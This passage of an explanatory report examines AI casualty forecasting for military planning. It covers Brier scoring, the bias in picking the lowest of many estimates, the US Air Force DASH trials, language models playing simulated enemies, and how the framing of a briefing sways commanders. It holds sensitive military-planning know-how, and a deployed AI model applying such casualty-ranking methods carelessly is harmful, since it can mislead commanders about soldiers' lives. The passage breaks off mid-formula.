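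A model can also copy an estimate from its prompt. *Not So Fast*, a critique by Good Judgment, a company whose human experts make forecasts for clients, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. An operator who types in the staff's own estimate and gets nearly the same number back has learned very little. People can also copy an estimate they have seen, so it is better to ask the personnel officer for a figure before showing him the software's.

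The staff can check whether the case resembles the data behind the model by asking for the closest past cases and looking for inputs outside their range, like the 600-soldier battalion in a tool with no data on forces below 800. The age of the data also matters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which language models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years as their training data grew older. A casualty model can become outdated much faster, for example if the enemy changed his drone tactics last month.

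### Scoring past forecasts

Checking past calibration requires a list of old forecasts and what happened afterwards. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. In this hypothetical record, a model forecast whether each of five missions would lose more than ten soldiers.

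| Mission | Forecast | More than ten lost? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 5 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.79, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.158. Mission 3 accounts for four-fifths of the total. Forecasting 50 percent every time would score 0.25, the reference point that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses. Forecasting 60 percent every time, which is how often the event happened, would score 0.24. The model did better than both, but five missions are far too few to rule out luck.

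Comparing a score with the base rate matters most when the event is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 missions end in disaster. A model that forecasts a 5 percent chance of disaster every time scores 0.0475, and one that always forecasts zero scores 0.05. Both scores look excellent and differ by only 0.0025, although the second model missed every disaster.

A staff choosing between plans needs more than good calibration. A model that gives every river crossing a 15 percent chance of heavy losses is perfectly calibrated if 15 percent of crossings have heavy losses, but its forecasts can't help a commander choose between crossings. Li and colleagues therefore split the Brier score into parts. One measures calibration, and another, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

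A staff with a long record of a model's forecasts can correct the model if it is regularly too confident. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard statistical adjustment improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

Old battles are an unreliable test of a language model's forecasts because its training data probably includes how they ended. A model that predicts 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War may be repeating a number from that data. Telling it to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which a 52 percent gap in Brier scores remained between forecasts made under this instruction and forecasts made without the information.

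A test on a past battle is convincing only if the model's training data ended before the battle began, because otherwise the model may have learned the outcome in training. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation. When their prompts told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, its forecasts were about as accurate as those from standard methods. When they asked for forecasts in real time, the answers were largely inaccurate and out of date.

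### Twenty missions without a disaster

Suppose a model estimates the risk of disaster at 5 percent per mission, a sceptical officer thinks it is 12 percent, and the next 20 missions all end without disaster. If the missions are independent, the chance of such a run is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, if the model is right, and 0.88 to the 20th power, or about 8 percent, if the officer is right. The run is therefore between four and five times as likely if the model is right, so someone who thought the two equally likely to be right beforehand should now give the model about an 82 percent chance. That leaves nearly one chance in five that the risk is more than twice the model's estimate.

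Twenty missions without a disaster rule out only a disaster risk above about 14 percent per mission, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 5 percent would take 59 missions without a disaster, and ruling out a risk above 1 percent would take 299. Few units fly or fight that many similar missions, and a unit that did would probably face a different enemy by the end.

A short run of successes also gives the most optimistic model the best score. After 20 missions without a disaster, a model that always forecasts a 12 percent risk of disaster has a Brier score of 0.0144, one that always forecasts 5 percent has 0.0025, and one that always forecasts 0 percent has a perfect 0. If the true risk is 12 percent, these scores rank the models in reverse order of accuracy.

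Failures can also give a misleading picture of a model's accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 missions a 10 percent risk each, there is still about a 13 percent chance that four or more will end in disaster. The model would then seem to have underestimated the risk by at least half.

Real military records provide weaker evidence than these calculations suggest, even when a staff keeps every forecast. Twenty missions in the same week against the same ineffective air defence crew may amount to little more than one test, because whatever kept the first aircraft safe also protected the rest. Commanders also tend to cancel the missions with the worst forecasts, so the record contains almost no outcomes for forecasts of 40 percent, and nobody learns whether those forecasts were right. Exercises can supply more cases, but they don't reproduce real enemy fire or the fear it causes.

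### How well AI systems predict world events

Since military records are thin, the best public evidence on AI forecasting comes from contests about politics, economics, sport and other news. AI systems have improved quickly in these contests. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, using a score on which zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25, and in the summer by 0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

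Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

Results from another contest, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects that those people worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts,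 which isn't how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus results are harder to dismiss because its professionals answer new questions each season.

By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly as good as the best people at forecasting tournament questions. Forecasting losses in a battle differs in several ways, including the information available. Tournament systems search the news, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one system's Brier score, where higher is worse, was 3.6 times as high in a live test without search.

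Li and colleagues gave their models only the question. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better, compared with about 0.216 for always giving the overall rate of "yes" answers. Newer and more expensive versions did no better. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because the study counted questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 as new, although one model's training data ran to January 2026. A headquarters would give its software secret intelligence, which may be better than the news or may contain false information planted by the enemy.

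Public forecasters can also use each other's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of American interest rates, partly by relying on trackers of that market. Military planners have no market forecast of the losses in a river crossing. ForecastBench draws some questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, but it generates them from a regular series of figures, and they don't cover the losses a particular plan would cause.

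Comparing plans requires conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark to check.

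Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show how a commander's choice of crossing would change losses. Suppose commanders in past wars used fords mainly when the enemy held the bridges in strength. Losses at fords would then be heavy, and a model trained on those crossings could correctly predict heavy losses whenever a commander chooses a ford. But the ford may have saved lives in every one of those battles, because attacking the bridge would have led to even heavier losses.

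The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. A military staff can do the same in its combat simulation, but it then learns about the simulated enemy, not the real one.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

A staff might compare 30 plans, each of which would cause 50 deaths. If its estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 deaths, about two-thirds of them will fall between 40 and 60. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 30 deaths. A commander who picks that plan because of its estimate will therefore expect about 30 deaths, although the plan would cause 50.

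No single estimate is biased here. The error comes from the selection, because the plan with the lowest number is very likely one whose estimate happened to be too low. It grows with the number of plans:

| Plans compared | Average of the lowest estimate | True cost of every plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 42 | 50 |
| 10 | 35 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 300 | 21 | 50 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If all 30 estimates are off by the same amount, for example because the model underrates the enemy's artillery everywhere, the error doesn't change which plan has the lowest predicted losses. Only the part of the error that differs between plans causes the selection problem.

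Real plans do differ, and then choosing the lowest estimate still helps. Let the true costs vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, as large as the errors. The lowest of 30 estimates will now read about 21, and the plan behind it will really cost about 36. The commander has saved about 14 lives compared with an average plan, but he should not expect to save 29. When the true differences and the errors are equally large, the best correction is to move the winning estimate halfway back to the average. In general,

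expected cost = average + (estimate − average) × T² ÷ (T² + E²)

where T is the standard deviation of the true costs and E that of the errors. A staff won't know either number exactly, but the formula shows that it should trust the winning number less when the estimates are noisy and the plans are alike.

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate also favours plans that nobody understands well. Suppose each of the 30 plans would again lose 50 lives, but 15 are familiar, with a typical error of 5, and 15 are unusual, with a typical error of 15. The lowest estimate among the familiar plans will be about 41, and the lowest among the unusual ones about 24. An unusual plan will nearly always be chosen, purely because its estimate is less reliable. This is a particular concern with software that can invent plans no army has tried.

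When a forecasting contest tests many forecasters, some will look skilled by luck. ForecastBench had tested 527 by 11 August 2026. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the market price, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would still identify about 26 as better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, corrected for the number of tests and found that none of the forecasters had beaten the price.

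The best remedy is to estimate the winning plan's losses again with a method that played no part in selecting it. In the first example the new estimate would average 50, which would show the commander the plan's likely losses. Running the same simulation again isn't enough, because it would repeat any mistake in its rules. The staff should also tell the commander how many plans it compared, because an estimate of 30 is more likely to be too low if it is the lowest of 300 than if it is the lowest of three.

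### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested software that could produce that many plans. The trial at Nellis in which 97 percent of one tool's plans and 48 percent of the human plans were viable was the third in a 2025 series called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, that summer, seven teams of developers built tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which makes the software about 400 times as fast per option. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave a figure of 16 times, so the gain depends heavily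 on what is measured.

Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account, that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to Collins, the systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. If they had ranked them by predicted deaths, with errors as large as in the example above, the top option could have had a prediction of 21 deaths when every option would actually result in 50.

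The reports disagree somewhat about whether the options were workable. Henley calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. General Claude said more cautiously that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be right, since people under time pressure make unworkable plans too. But if 30 percent of 6,000 options are faulty, an officer who spends a minute on each option would need 100 hours to find the 1,800 faulty ones.

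The mistakes were also hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes the general's example, in which the software assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. An error like this can make a loss forecast too low. If the simulation also ignores clouds, it will count the enemy's guns as destroyed and predict fewer deaths among the soldiers who advance past them. When plans are ranked from fewest predicted losses to most, faulty plans of this kind will collect near the top, where a commander is most likely to choose one.

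DASH-3, held in September 2025, used broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the human planners' 48 percent. He had deliberately taken the planners outside their normal training, given them about 20 pages to read and put them under time pressure. One had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The gap between the humans and the AI tools might have been much smaller with experienced planners working on familiar problems.

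The 97 percent figure also has problems. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that simulation limits kept the test from fully including weather, and that staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake seen in DASH-2. The figure is also the score of the best of several tools, so it may include some best-of-many error. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90 percent and the Air Force rated 30 options from each, the best score would average about 97 percent. Such luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it could make one vendor look better than the rest when it isn't.

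Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. A lieutenant who took part told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them as a starting point seems sensible.

The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that analysts were still working through the data two months later, and that Ohlund described early signs of faster decisions and more options. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered another round in September. Henley's two official accounts of DASH in 2025 contain no predicted casualties, so DASH provides evidence about speed and workability but not about whether software can predict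 which plan will result in fewer deaths.

### The enemy in the simulation

How plans rank by predicted losses also depends on how the simulated enemy responds. In this hypothetical example, a staff has estimated the deaths under each of two plans for three enemy responses.

| Enemy response | Plan A, over the bridges | Plan B, through the ford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in its trenches | 20 | 35 |
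| Shells the bridges | 90 | 30 |
| Counterattacks at the ford | 25 | 110 |

Which plan is better depends on how the enemy is assumed to respond. If the enemy always stays put, Plan A is better. If the staff gives the three responses chances of 50, 40 and 10 percent, Plan B is better because it loses 40.5 lives on average, while Plan A loses 48.5. If the enemy anticipates each plan and chooses the most damaging response, Plan A is better because it loses 90 lives, while Plan B loses 110.

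Many simulated enemies are simple. COA-GPT's opponents followed fixed orders, and *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a war-game test for language models, notes that existing data for modelling opponents are often based on fixed strategies or on games where each side can see everything. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planning system in which one part generates plans and another plays an enemy that counters them as they unfold. The simulation includes weapon ranges, chance in whether shots hit, and the effect of suppressing fire. This can expose a plan that works only if the defenders don't react. But the enemy is still a model, and a plan can win by exploiting patterns in how that model behaves.

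Language models can play the enemy more freely, but their behaviour varies from one model to the next. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which five models took part in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. The review also reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

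A language model that escalates readily will counterattack more often, which makes the ford look worse in the table. A staff that switches models could therefore reverse its ranking of the plans without learning anything new about the real enemy. The ranking could also change when the prompt names a different country, since the same model may then behave differently.

The models in those studies are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports "sophisticated reasoning" by newer models in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examines their choices in scenarios about escalation and arms control. A more capable model playing the enemy can help find weaknesses in a plan. But a real enemy general may be cautious, badly informed or under orders to hold ground of no value, and a model that reasons better than he does can still predict his actions badly.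 Making decisions about nuclear war is also very different from predicting where a battery will move overnight.

The US Air Force intends to use the same AI tools for both sides in its war games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, confirmed this on 30 November 2026. He also said that adversaries "may think differently than we do" and that the Air Force doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side. He hopes that AI "personas" of commanders might help. Using one tool for both sides is convenient, but the simulated enemy may then have the same blind spots as the planner. If the tool overlooks a ford when it plans the attack, it may also leave the ford undefended when it plays the enemy. A human planner who then suggests crossing there will get a very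 low loss estimate.

Planners have little recent fighting against which to check a persona of an enemy such as China. *WGSR-Bench* proposes a two-stage test in which a model infers an opponent's traits from past actions, then uses those traits to predict the next moves. An intelligence staff could try this on an enemy it has already fought for a few months, withholding the latest weeks from the model to check its predictions.

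A staff can also choose among its 300 plans using one simulated enemy, then estimate the chosen plan's losses against a second one that it did not use to make the choice. Ideally, an officer who knows the real opponent plays the second enemy. If the estimate rises from 30 deaths to 70, the lower figure probably depended on the first enemy's habits.

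## Putting the forecast to the commander

An operator with a sound forecast still has to put it into words. In the hypothetical crossing at the northern bend, 10 of the battalion's 600 soldiers die in 70 percent of the simulated runs, 40 die in 25 percent, and 200 die in 5 percent. The briefing officer can accurately describe this result in many ways.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
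| Lives saved or lost | On average, 573 soldiers survive | On average, 27 soldiers die |
| Words or numbers | A disaster is very unlikely | There is a 5 percent chance of 200 dead |
| One figure or several | 27 die | 10, 40 or 200 die |
| Total or rate | 27 deaths | 4.5 percent of the battalion |
| Order | The bend, then the ford | The ford, then the bend |
| Assumptions | There is a 5 percent chance of 200 dead | There is a 5 percent chance of 200 dead, because we assumed a 5 percent chance that the enemy moves more guns up |

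Describing a forecast in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, or listing the plans in a different order, doesn't change the information the commander receives. If he chooses differently as a result, that is a pure framing effect. A vague word, a single figure or a missing assumption is different because it withholds information he could use.

### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known test of this wording. The researchers asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia about two programmes to combat a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in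 terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so both groups had the same options. But 72 percent of the first group chose the certain result, compared with 22 percent of the second. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points for groups of this size.

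Tversky and Kahneman explain the gap with *prospect theory*, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. For the same reason, 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, so people choose the gamble.

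This result doesn't apply directly to the river. Suppose about 30 soldiers die at the ford in nearly every run, which makes the ford the predictable option and the bend the gamble. The gamble in the disease problem went badly two times in three, while the bend leads to disaster one time in 20. According to prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight. A commander could therefore avoid the bend even when the briefing gives the forecast in deaths, which would otherwise encourage him to gamble.

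The effect can also be much smaller. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel in which it largely disappeared once he took account of how people interpret the numbers. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Those two statements aren't equivalent, so a reader who prefers the first isn't being inconsistent. A briefing officer can avoid the ambiguity by always giving both numbers, 573 alive and 27 dead. The paper also cites a study in seven European countries in which people took fewer risks in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about a bomb. The 50-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a headquarters.

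### Officers, agents and language models

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and physicians, so it isn't limited to students. Experience may make it worse. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013) gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 risky choices, framed as gains and as losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. But only 36 agents took part, all from one unnamed federal agency, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2013).

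In *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, Roblyer (2009) asked American military officers and defence civilians whether they would attack a target, after telling them its value, the estimated number of civilian casualties, and whether their side was winning or losing the war. Higher casualty estimates reduced support for the attack. But when the target's value and the casualty estimate were both high, participants who believed they were losing were less sensitive to the civilian harm and more likely to attack. Roblyer found a similar pattern in six years of Israeli attacks during the second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in 2000.

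Whether a side is losing doesn't depend on how a briefing is worded, and an army close to defeat may have good reasons to value a target more. But the briefing officer decides how prominent the losses are. Tversky and Kahneman point out that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are trying to win back their losses. Opening a briefing with the week's casualties could similarly make a commander more willing to accept a risky plan presented next.

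Framing also affects language models' choices, which matters if a model drafts the recommendation. Payne had five models choose among three options with the same average payoff but different risks. In a border dispute, they chose to negotiate, the safest option, 67.5 percent of the time when the text stressed what they could gain and 25.2 percent of the time when it stressed what they could lose. In a trade dispute, they showed no such shift (82 and 88 percent). Payne emphasises the military scenarios, but the largest effect by far came from a sports match. In that scenario, the team was tied in one version and 15 points behind in the other, so more than the wording changed.

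The effect vanished when Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form. A model that had read the story version could still show the effect after calculating the average payoff, so arithmetic in its answer doesn't rule the effect out. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator can check by asking for a recommendation three times, with the results given as lives saved, as lives lost and as a bare table of numbers. The operator should tell the commander if the recommendation changes.

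### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The condition in a conditional forecast can itself mislead. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose, in an epidemic, between a certain loss of 75 lives and an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Most preferred the gamble. When both probabilities were simply divided by ten, so that the choice was between a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 percent chance of losing 100, most preferred to risk the 75.

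In another version, there was a 10 percent chance that a particular virus was the cause, and lives were at risk only if it was. In that case, people could choose between a certain 75 deaths and an 80 percent chance of 100. Overall, the choice was again between a 10 percent chance of 75 deaths and an 8 percent chance of 100, but people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*.

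Suppose a briefing officer says, "If the enemy counterattacks, Plan A loses 75 soldiers, and Plan B has an 80 percent chance of losing 100." If the chance of a counterattack is 10 percent, he should add that the overall risk is a 10 percent chance of losing 75 soldiers under Plan A and an 8 percent chance of losing 100 under Plan B. Otherwise the commander may choose as though the counterattack were certain.

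Descriptions of protective measures can mislead in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked it better when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A staff could likewise describe a smokescreen as "removing the threat from the northern battery" or as "halving the risk from artillery". Both descriptions are true if there are two equally dangerous batteries, but the first will probably sound better.

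Separate briefings on operations that happen together can also lead a commander to choose a worse combination of plans. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices about money at the same time, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that was worse in every respect than a pair that only 3 percent picked. When a different group of 86 saw the combined results of each pair, everyone chose the better one. A commander who approves two river crossings on the same morning should therefore see their combined losses on one page.

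### "Very unlikely" or 5 percent

Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found that readers give the same probability word different values. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) traces the controversy about using numbers instead to his 1964 work. Official scales only partly solve the problem. In the 2015 American intelligence directive, "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80 percent. If "very unlikely" mirrors it, the phrase covers risks of up to 20 percent. An officer could then truthfully call 200 deaths at the bend "very unlikely" whether the risk was 5 or 20 percent, although the average number of deaths would be 27 at 5 percent and 54 at 20 percent.

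A number is clearer than even a well-chosen word, but better lists of probability terms help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based their lists on evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these lists better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

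Some institutions have resisted stating likelihood as a number. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products. Friedman and colleagues add that US Army doctrine tells planners to find the action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to say what that chance is. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". A plan with a 20 percent chance of success can be the best available and still not be worth carrying out.

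The main argument against numerical probabilities is that they make a forecast look more rigorous than it is. A 2007 US intelligence estimate left them out because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them lieutenant colonels or colonels. The officials read about an invented hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission and rated how strongly they supported it on a seven-point scale. Some saw the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw percentages, such as 65 percent.

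In the main sample of 208 officials, numbers made almost no difference to support overall (a drop of 0.10 points, p = 0.49), though they should have increased it if the fear were right. The only clear effect among the nine scenarios was a drop of 0.92 points for a hostage rescue with middling odds. One such result in nine comparisons could easily be luck, but support was also lower with numbers in a second sample of 199 officials who read only that scenario, averaging 4.52 compared with 5.33 with words. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points across all scenarios.

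The experiment offers some evidence that numbers make officials more careful, and none that numbers make them reckless. This is possibly because people read "likely" as more than 65 percent, so the odds looked worse when given as a number. If so, this is the same problem Kent found, and another reason to use numbers.

The people who produce the numbers are a bigger concern. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs. Those who gave percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases describing likelihood, especially if they were poor forecasters to begin with. An operator should therefore be more careful with a percentage he has estimated himself than with one from a method whose past forecasts have been scored for accuracy.

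### The first number and the exact number

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, even after learning that it is incomplete. Suppose a commander would have guessed 40 deaths on his own, and he gives that guess and the first figure he hears equal weight. He will expect 25 deaths if the briefing opens with the median of 10, and 120 if it opens with the worst case of 200. If he writes down his own guess beforehand, he can at least see how far the briefing has moved his estimate.

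The order of other information matters too. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research with Patriot air defence teams in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas. Experienced personnel, alone and in pairs, interpreted the same information differently depending on the order in which it arrived, which could lead them to different conclusions. They favoured the earlier information if they could explain away the latest item, and otherwise favoured the latest. If the same applies to plans, presenting them in sequence could favour either the first or the last, so the staff should show them side by side, with the same measures for each.

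Evidence on how people respond to numbers from AI is thinner. Language models themselves can anchor heavily on numbers they are given, as when GPT-4.5's forecasts almost copied the market prices in its prompt. Michael Hay, an army research psychologist, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute that soldiers can mistake confident, precise AI output for definitive guidance when it is only a statistical prediction. But he presents no experiment, and he calls on the army to test how confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators influence soldiers' decisions. Friedman and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, but the officials they studied read round percentages from human analysts, and "26.8 deaths" from a machine may well seem more certain than "about 27".

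A range can also mislead the commander. A "95 percent range of 10 to 40" would be accurate for the bend but leave out the disaster. "Between 10 and 200" includes the disaster but doesn't show that 200 is much less likely than 10. The commander needs each outcome with its probability.

The commander also needs to know how firm those probabilities are. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability of a judgement from analysts' confidence in it. A 5 percent risk based on hundreds of similar crossings deserves more confidence than one based on a single officer's guess about the enemy's guns, because the officer's estimate could rise to 20 percent by morning.

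A total or a rate given alone can obscure the scale of the losses. A death rate of 4.5 percent means 27 deaths in this battalion but 675 in a division of 15,000. A plan that "cuts deaths by a quarter" might save one life or 100, depending on how many deaths were expected without it. Giving the number of deaths with the size of the force makes the scale clear.

### Two briefings of the same forecast

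A briefing officer who wants to cross at the northern bend could say this:

> "We recommend the northern bend. The model forecasts that 573 of our 600 soldiers will survive. Heavy losses are very unlikely. More soldiers would die at the ford."

A fair briefing of the same forecast might be:

> "You can cross at the northern bend or at the ford. At the bend, 27 of our 600 soldiers die on average and 573 survive, but the result varies: 10 die in 70 percent of runs, 40 in 25 percent, and 200 in 5 percent. At the ford, about 30 die in nearly every run. The 200 deaths happen when the enemy moves more guns up overnight. The model uses a 5 percent chance of that, and our intelligence officer says the chance is 20 percent. If it is above about 7 percent, fewer soldiers die at the ford on average. The figures cover deaths in the first 24 hours and leave out the wounded. Nobody has checked the model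 against a real river crossing."

The fair version opens with the choice, because opening with a recommendation could anchor the commander's judgment before he has heard any evidence. It gives the numbers of both deaths and survivors, alongside the total of 600. It leaves out the 95.5 percent figure because the decimal suggests more accuracy than the forecast has.

The statement "Heavy losses are very unlikely" has been removed because its truth depends on an unstated threshold. The operator defines heavy losses as more than 30 deaths, and the risk of that is 30 percent, which few people would call very unlikely. The three outcomes and their probabilities let the commander apply his own threshold.

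In the misleading version, the ford correctly has more expected deaths than the bend, 30 compared with 27, but this assumes a 5 percent chance that the guns move. Crossing at the bend would lead to about 18 deaths if the guns stay put and 200 if they move, so the two crossings are equal when the chance of a move is about 7 percent (18 + 182 × 0.07 is about 30). At the intelligence officer's estimate of 20 percent, the ford is clearly better. This is the most important change, because it shows the commander that his decision depends on how likely the guns are to move.

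The last two sentences state the limits of the forecast. "Will survive" could suggest that 573 soldiers will be unhurt, though many may be wounded. A commander who hears "the model forecasts" may assume that somebody has tested the model.

An officer who prefers the ford could mislead just as easily by opening with "A third of the battalion could die at the bend". That is also true, but it leaves out that this happens in one run in 20.

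### Whether a fuller briefing takes too long

Commanders may object that they don't have time for all this, and some evidence supports them. In Friedman and colleagues' second sample, officials who read percentages were more willing to delay the decision and gather information than those who read words (4.11 versus 3.14 on the seven-point scale). Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. Hay warns that too much data can paralyse leaders, particularly when their staff struggle to explain what it means.

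The fair briefing takes only slightly longer to give. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, it takes less than 50 seconds, compared with about 13 for the misleading one. The difference would have used less than 1 percent of the time saved in the Moroccan exercise where an AI platform reportedly cut a decision from two or three hours to three minutes. Training can also be quick. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The training covered judging uncertainty, not giving or hearing briefings, but it suggests that such habits don't require a long course.

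Hesitation is the more serious drawback, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the commander could learn by waiting. If scouts can report on the guns before the boats leave, waiting for their report does no harm and could prevent 200 deaths. If they can't, the staff should say so and remind the commander that staying on the near bank may also lead to deaths.

Hay's warning about overload justifies leaving out figures that couldn't change the decision, but not leaving out the risk of disaster. In an emergency, the officer could include that risk in a briefing about as long as the misleading one: "We'd lose about 18 lives at the bend if the guns stay and 200 if they move. We'd lose about 30 at the ford either way. Our intelligence officer puts the chance of a move at 20 percent."

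## How far operators and commanders trust the machine

A commander can hear a fair briefing and still give the machine's forecast too much or too little weight. When the forecast is a number, the right weight can be calculated.

Suppose a staff officer expects an attack to cause 100 casualties and the software predicts 60. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The officer's past estimates typically missed by 20 casualties and the software's by 10. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the software a weight of

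w = S² ÷ (S² + M²)

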